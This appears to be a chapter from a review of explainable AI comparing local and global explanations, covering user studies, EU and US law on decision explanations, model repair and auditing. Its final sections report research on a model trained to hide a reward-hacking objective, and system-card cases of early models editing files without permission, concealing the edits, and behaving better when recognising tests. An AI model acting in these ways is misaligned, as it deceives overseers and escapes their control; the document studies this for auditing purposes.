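Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on the measure used. In the worked model, score = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the refused applicant has long employment, a steady salary and flexible repayments, and her Shapley values are (1, −1, −1). Suppose a reader turns these into a rule in which long employment adds a point, a steady salary and flexible repayments each subtract one, and the opposite values have the opposite effects. The rule gives the right decision for her and for the three applicants who differ from her in one feature, but the wrong decision for the other four. The explanation would therefore score 100% in a counterfactual test that changes one feature at a time, but 50%, the same as guessing, in a forward test with all eight applicants.

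A reader who knew the global rule "approve if income and loan match" would pass both tests, but one who knew only the global averages, mean absolute SHAP values of (1, 1, 1), would have no basis for a prediction in either.

### Predicting the model's output

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simulation tests in 2017, but early versions had flaws. Some asked participants to predict the same outputs that the explanations described, and a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which gives the answer away. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, separated the explained examples from the test questions in their forward test:

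1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer.

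Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. All five explanation methods were local: LIME, anchors, prototypes (which compare the input with a similar training example), a series of small edits that leads to a different output, and a combination of these four. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations.

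| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses differently. Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on census data and prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were also wide, at roughly 8 to 13 points either way. Still, every method had a positive estimate in the counterfactual test and only two did in the forward test, as one would expect if local explanations mainly teach people about single cases. Memory may also have contributed to this difference, because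 participants couldn't look back at the examples during the forward test.

An anchor may not help people when a change to the input means its condition no longer holds. In one case, the anchor for a positive review was the word "bittersweet", and the altered review replaced that word with "teary". The anchor therefore did not help participants answer this question.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME and the combined method received the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing an explanation they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings and accuracy could have a small relationship, but ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test.

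### Overrating one's understanding of the whole model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people without technical training can work out how a whole model behaves from local explanations. They suspected that participants would have an "illusion of explanatory depth", a psychology term for thinking you understand how a device works until you have to explain it.

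Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a random forest's predicted risk of default for each, and colours showed the SHAP value of every feature. They could load more requests or invent their own. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
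| Exploring predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring predictions with SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, people with a moderator answered 2.85 questions correctly on average and people online answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. By the end, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

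People who learn they got three out of eight questions right are likely to feel less confident, whatever kind of explanation they used. The drop from 4.60 to 3.95 in the moderated group is better evidence for an illusion, because it came after people tried to write down how the model worked and before they had any feedback. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much SHAP contributed to the modest scores.

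Interactions between features caused some of the difficulty. Participants noticed them but often misjudged how much they mattered. Some remembered a pattern such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people understood the individual explanations but couldn't tell how representative they were.

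### Judging whether a model is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared local and global explanations directly. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of its predictions from 1 to 7. Half of the workers saw a model trained on the raw data, and half saw one trained on data processed to reduce racial bias. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation:

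- **Influence (global):** how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- **Demographic (global):** what share of people with each feature value had the predicted outcome.
- **Sensitivity (local):** which changes to this defendant's features would change the prediction.
- **Case-based (local):** how many identical defendants had the predicted outcome, or what happened to the most similar one.

Every worker judged predictions about six defendants. For two of the defendants, the raw-data model would have made a different prediction if their race alone had been different. Workers rated these two predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations than with global ones. However, only one difference between a local and a global style, sensitivity versus influence, was significant at the 5% level.

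The sensitivity explanation had an obvious advantage because it told participants directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. Even so, it affected only participants who objected to the use of race. The roughly one-third who considered using race fair or were neutral did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the processed one.

The statistical results don't show that global explanations are better at revealing bias in the whole model, although one might expect them to be. Global explanations did raise the fairness ratings given by people who already trusted machine learning. But a persuasive explanation of a biased model could also raise ratings, so a higher rating is not a success in itself. The difference in ratings between cases that deserve different ratings is more informative.

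### Local, global or both

Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, studied a system that recommends research papers. Its global explanation listed the 80 terms with the most weight, and its local explanations gave two to four terms for each paper. In the first experiment, 15 researchers used one kind and then the other, and another 15 used both together. Those who used both together felt more able to say how the system should improve, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

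The second experiment, with 30 researchers, also tested performance on two tasks. Radensky and colleagues expected local explanations to be better for recognising irrelevant recommendations, and global explanations to be better for predicting which relevant paper the system would rank too low. No difference in accuracy was significant in either task. On one of two topics, people with both kinds of explanation took longer to find irrelevant papers than people with one kind, but a follow-up with time limits didn't confirm that any kind was better. Computer scientists can usually judge a paper from its title, so they may not have needed explanations.

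More recent comparisons rely mostly on opinions. In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts rated diagrams of the causes behind software agents' behaviour. The local diagrams scored 4.63 for helping them understand and 4.38 for being sufficient, compared with 4.50 and 3.75 for the global one. All the averages are multiples of one eighth, up to rounding, which suggests a very small panel. The global diagram left out the direction of each effect. One expert thought this sensible, because averages can mislead, but noted that users might still want an overall impression. The global diagram's lower ratings may therefore reflect the missing directions as much as its scope.

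*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to charts that explained predictions. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.36 for local charts and 0.32 for global ones, and its effect on trust was almost the same for both. These results measure the benefit of adding text, so they don't show which kind of chart is more useful. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the more certain model more, and used the local and global images about equally.

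Studies conflict partly because they test different tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that global explanations helped in tasks such as predicting reoffending, where people can't easily see how a row of data leads to an outcome. Some of these studies also found that global explanations prevented excessive trust. In tasks where people could check an explanation by reading the text themselves, global explanations only added work.

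Radensky and colleagues cite a study in which novices preferred local explanations of a model and experts preferred global ones. They also cite an experiment in which people evaluated software agents best when they had both kinds of explanation. Preferring an explanation doesn't show that it improves performance, but people who already know how models work may get more from a global explanation than novices do.

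### Knowing when to rely on the model

If a model is right in 80% of cases, a person who always follows it will also be right in 80%. To do better, she must overrule it mainly when it is wrong. Researchers can check whether people do this by recording how often they accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones, but many studies report only how much people trust the model or how often they follow it.

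*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared how people behaved when given ordinary counterfactuals, which name a single new value, or interval counterfactuals, which give a range. Only the interval version made people rely on the model significantly more than a control group did. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case, because people in every group then followed the model most of the time. Greater reliance is useful only if the model is reliable, so this result doesn't show that people made better decisions.

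Explanations can also make people rely more on a model's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which rule-based or example-based explanations made people follow a model more often, even when it was wrong. It also describes an experiment in which explaining single predictions had no significant effect on trust beyond that of showing the model's confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which concerns breast cancer care, reports that earlier evidence on trust is mixed.

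Whether an explanation helps may depend partly on whether it gives people new information. Radensky and colleagues report that in two studies where people and the model performed about equally well, explanations improved joint performance and calibrated trust no more than showing the model's confidence did. Explanations did help in a question-answering task, perhaps because they showed people evidence they hadn't seen. By contrast, a list of SHAP values only assigns weights to facts a loan officer already has.

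### Language models' explanations of their own answers

People can ask a language model to explain its answer in words. Calderon and Reichart found such explanations in nearly half of the interpretability papers on language models from outside the field of language processing. Each explanation is local, but it often states a general principle, so researchers can test whether the model follows that principle elsewhere. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets people infer the model's answers to other questions and whether those inferences are correct.

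Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) and a related question. They predicted how GPT-4 would answer the related question, then read its explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
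|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose a lot, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The accuracy gain was largest, at six points, when the second question added relevant facts to the first. For questions that another language model had written, accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly.

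The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the second question, and misled people when they contained a plausible detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

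Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Their accuracy rose much more, by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. The models first decided whether they could infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from attempting more questions. On the questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time. Results with language models as predictors are therefore weak evidence about people.

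This matters because the largest recent experiment used only language models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly real records from tables about health, income and similar subjects. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The measure was

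gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved. It ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's experiment gained about 5%, although the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

A model's own explanation helped predictors more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the men and women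 changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

The results also depend on what the model has to explain. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped with predictions about news summaries, but much less with medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models explained odd behaviour and mistakes in their replies to open-ended requests. Their explanations did not help other language models predict what the two models would do after a change to the request. Training the two models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong.

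There is also a limit to how predictable a language model can be. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If a model approves a particular loan in 70% of runs, even someone who understands it perfectly can predict a single run correctly at most 70% of the time. In a fair test, researchers would therefore run the model several times and ask people to predict how often it approves the loan.

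## Contesting decisions, repairing models and auditing systems

People usually want an explanation so they can act on it. An applicant may want a local explanation to help overturn a refusal, and an auditor may want a global one to establish whether a system is safe or fair. A developer fixing a fault often starts with one strange prediction, but has to find out how general the fault is before changing the model.

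### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, she can give her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean how the system works in general or why it decided against her.

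In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it created only a right to a general description of the system. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave it the same meaning, although people can invoke it after a decision. Selbst and Powles objected that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest.

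The two readings have very different results for the refused applicant in the worked model, who has a steady salary and wants flexible repayments. A general description, such as "we score employment, income and loan type, and approve positive scores", is the same for all eight applicants and gives her nothing to dispute. If the bank instead tells her that it refused her because it turns down salaried people who want flexible repayments, she can check that it recorded both facts correctly, or argue that the rule makes no sense.

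### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found her not creditworthy. The firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this disclosure was inadequate, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling decided the firm had already done enough. The customer sued again, and the second Austrian court asked the CJEU what the firm had to disclose.

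Article 22 still covered the case, although the refusal came from the phone company and the score from another firm. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies strongly on it when deciding on a contract.

The CJEU reasoned from the right to contest, much as Selbst and Powles had. People can't effectively challenge a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The court therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result in the individual case. The company must explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. So a complete global explanation may fail the legal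 test because the person affected can't follow it.

The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU did not rule that a counterfactual is always sufficient, nor did it require any particular method.

Checking that an explanation is true is harder. A court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. This was sensible because many different rules could have produced her score, and data on other people can rule most of them out. But such data may be private, and the formula may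 be a trade secret. The CJEU held that in such cases the firm must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### Individual decisions and system information in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate provisions for local and global explanations. Article 86 (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers individual decisions. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it enough information to interpret its output, including the system's accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

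| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The organisation that controls the data | The organisation that uses the system | The system's developer |
| To whom | The person affected | The person affected | The organisation that uses the system |
| When | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Decisions with serious effects that rely on a listed high-risk system | All high-risk systems |
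| What | How the procedure produced this result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How the system behaves and how to use it |
| Scope | Mainly local | Local | Mainly global |

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect, because it is limited to high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Its main use may be when a loan officer makes the final decision.

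A bank can't satisfy Article 86 by forwarding what it received under Article 13, because an applicant could know that the model is right 90% of the time, or that it is less accurate for self-employed people, and still not know why it refused her. A regulator also couldn't learn how accurate the model is for self-employed people from a file of individual explanations.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety laws. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and the December 2027 date applies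 to them. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general application date as unchanged, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Probably no one can use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts every credit model now in use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint about a fully automated refusal.

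Official guidance is also incomplete. The CJEU relied on GDPR guidelines that data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. These recommend explaining the criteria behind a decision simply, with tangible examples. For the AI Act, FPF listed guidelines on classifying high-risk systems among the documents that the Commission still had to issue in July 2026. The Commission also has to write guidelines on a set of requirements that includes Article 13.

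### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just cite its internal policy or a failure to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered.

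The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of finding the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose that the pass mark is 55 and the scorecard adds up points for employment and income:

| | Employment points | Income points |
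|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 35 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 15 | 40 |

She is 20 points below the average for all applicants on employment and 15 below on income, so employment is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she is 5 points short on employment and 20 short on income, so income is the main reason. Both answers are legally acceptable. For a scorecard that just adds up points, the shortfalls from the overall average are also her Shapley values with the sign reversed. So American lenders were choosing a baseline long before researchers argued about baselines for attributions.

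The rule becomes harder to apply when the model contains interactions. The refused applicant's Shapley values of (1, −1, −1) would make "steady salary" a principal reason for the refusal. She would probably think this was a mistake, because a salary counts against her only when combined with flexible repayments.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders can't excuse vague reasons by saying that their algorithm is hard to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that they can't tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

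### Counterfactuals as a legal proposal

Later in 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Russell proposed a practical compromise in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They suggested that companies tell people which small changes would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000.

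They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The bank wouldn't have to publish its model, so trade secrets would be less of an obstacle, and the applicant wouldn't need to understand machine learning. If she in fact earns £46,000, she knows that the bank has made a mistake. The CJEU's suggestion about changes in personal data is similar, but the court was interpreting the GDPR, whereas Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed something companies could do even without a legal duty.

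A counterfactual is less useful for challenging the rule itself, because it shows where one applicant stands relative to the threshold but doesn't justify the threshold. In 2020, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticized counterfactuals and American-style reasons more broadly. There are usually many true explanations, and the company that made the decision chooses which ones the applicant sees.

This can hide discrimination. Suppose that the worked model used the applicant's sex in place of her kind of income, with +1 for men and −1 for women. The decisions would be:

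| | Fixed instalments | Flexible repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Men | approve | refuse |
| Women | refuse | approve |

The bank can truthfully tell a woman it refused for fixed instalments that it would have approved her for flexible repayments. It would also have approved a man who made an otherwise identical application. If she hears only the first reason, she may switch to flexible repayments and never suspect that her sex affected the decision. The bank could give every woman it refuses the same true and harmless-looking explanation.

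A simple global check would miss the problem too. If men and women each split their applications evenly between the two kinds of loan, the bank approves half of each group. The discrimination appears only in a regional comparison, among people who want the same kind of loan, where the bank approves 100% of one sex and 0% of the other.

Requiring the bank to report every single change that would reverse a decision would expose this model, but not one that ignores sex and relies on something that differs between men and women, such as career breaks. Each refused woman would correctly learn that her career break was the reason, but only a comparison of many applicants would show that the rule mostly affects women. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledged that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias, so regulators still have to collect data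 on groups.

### Repairing a model

A developer who reacts to one explanation can easily repair the wrong thing. Suppose the refused applicant in the worked model complains, and the bank decides that flexible repayments should no longer count against anyone. It treats every applicant as if she wanted fixed instalments, so the score becomes x1 + 2·x2. The two kinds of salaried applicants who want flexible repayments now get loans. But the two kinds with irregular earnings who want flexible repayments lose theirs, because that choice had counted in their favour. The repair reverses four of the eight decisions, but the bank intended only two of those changes.

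Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar documented a more careful repair in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021). They examined an image classifier that recognised tennis rackets partly by relying on the people in the picture. A developer can test for this in one photograph by hiding the person and checking whether the model still detects the racket. This test is a local counterfactual, and the prediction could change for several reasons. The player's hand may have made the racket easier to see, or the edit itself may have disrupted the prediction.

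The researchers therefore repeated the test on many photographs, and the prediction changed 63% of the time when they hid the people. This measured across the model's predictions a pattern they had seen in single pictures. They still had to judge whether the pattern was a fault. People often hold rackets, so seeing a person can help the model identify one, but it should also recognize a racket lying on a bench.

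They changed the model only after that. They added edited photographs to the training data so that the presence of a person no longer helped to predict a racket, and trained the network on the result. The repaired model was more accurate on data where the shortcut didn't help. This is the right test for such a repair, because removing a shortcut may lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, where people and rackets often appear together. Testing the original picture alone would show only that the developer had fixed that picture.

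The amount of checking depends on how the model is built. The pneumonia model's term for asthma applied the same way to every patient, so a doctor who found it had found the general fault. The horse classifier's reliance on a source tag appeared only in pictures that had one. For a large network, developers usually have to measure how widespread a fault is.

### Why a few explained cases can't support an audit

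One case can prove that a system is capable of a particular behavior. If a bank's model refuses a woman and approves a man whose application is otherwise identical, the model uses sex in at least one decision. But failing to find such a case doesn't prove that the model never uses sex, unless the tests cover every possible input.

Random sampling can at least put an upper limit on how common an undetected fault is likely to be. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that none of n random cases shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who examines 100 random decisions has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of all decisions. With 300, the chance falls to 5%. In general, she needs about 3/p cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. For a fault in one case out of 100,000, that is about 300,000 cases, far more than anyone could explain by hand.

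This calculation makes two generous assumptions. One is that the cases are random, although people often choose to explain cases that look strange or that someone has complained about. The other is that the auditor recognises the fault whenever it occurs. In the example with men and women, she could read hundreds of true explanations about loan types without noticing anything wrong.

Some audits don't need explanations of decisions. As Calderon and Reichart point out, a regulator who compares a model's performance on two groups needs enough outcomes from both, but not the exact cause of each decision. Explanations become more useful when the comparison shows a difference and someone has to find its source, or when the auditor doesn't yet know what to measure.

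### The search for a hidden objective

Auditors of language models often don't know what kind of fault to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether people could find a fault without knowing this. They deliberately gave a model an undesirable goal and asked other researchers to find it.

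The goal was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting many of these biases, and also trained it not to reveal its goal. Afterwards, it also exploited biases that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is evidence of a general goal, because a set of separately learned habits wouldn't extend to new biases.

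Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into internal features much as transcoders do.

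A model might unexpectedly put chocolate in a recipe for a savoury dish. If internal features active during that reply are also active on documents about reward models, this is evidence about why the model wrote it, but not yet evidence of an objective. To establish an objective, an auditor has to show that the same explanation accounts for other odd behaviour, and preferably that it predicts new examples.

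The study's great strength is that the right answer was known. It provides less evidence about which tools an auditor needs, because the three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data. Their advantage over the fourth team could have come mostly from reading the training documents. All four teams also examined the same faulty model, so the results don't show how often such methods would lead auditors to suspect a hidden objective in a normal model. An objective planted through thousands of documents on one theme may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

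### What developers report from inside their models

Developers now include some evidence of this kind in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes rare episodes in which early versions did something they apparently recognised as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one, the model found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. Internal features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Anthropic concluded that the early versions knew they were being deceptive in these episodes, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

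That conclusion rests on individual transcripts. The card also makes a general claim about the model's behaviour, that such episodes made up less than 0.001% of interactions. This figure comes from monitoring a large number of interactions rather than explaining the few that Anthropic examined closely. The two kinds of evidence support each other, but neither can replace the other, because the features are evidence of what happened inside the model and the rate is evidence of how common concealment is.

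Using the same features as a general alarm for deception would be a further step. Suppose they are active in 90% of deceptive interactions and 1% of innocent ones. If one interaction in 100,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be genuine. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the features are active in innocent interactions, which can't be learned by studying suspicious transcripts.

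The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes another case. During training, the model worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem but kept writing a different one, which the training data wrongly marked as correct. Internal features that researchers associated with panic and anxiety were active as it went back and forth. This is evidence about what the network represented in such transcripts, but it doesn't establish that the model generally panics when it makes mistakes, or that it feels anything.

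Interventions across many scenarios better support claims about a whole model. For the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal features related to recognising artificial situations, then repeated its behavioural tests. Suppressing some of these features made the model misbehave more often. This suggests that its good behaviour in the tests depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which someone reading individual transcripts could suspect but not measure. The result still covers only the scenarios that Anthropic wrote.
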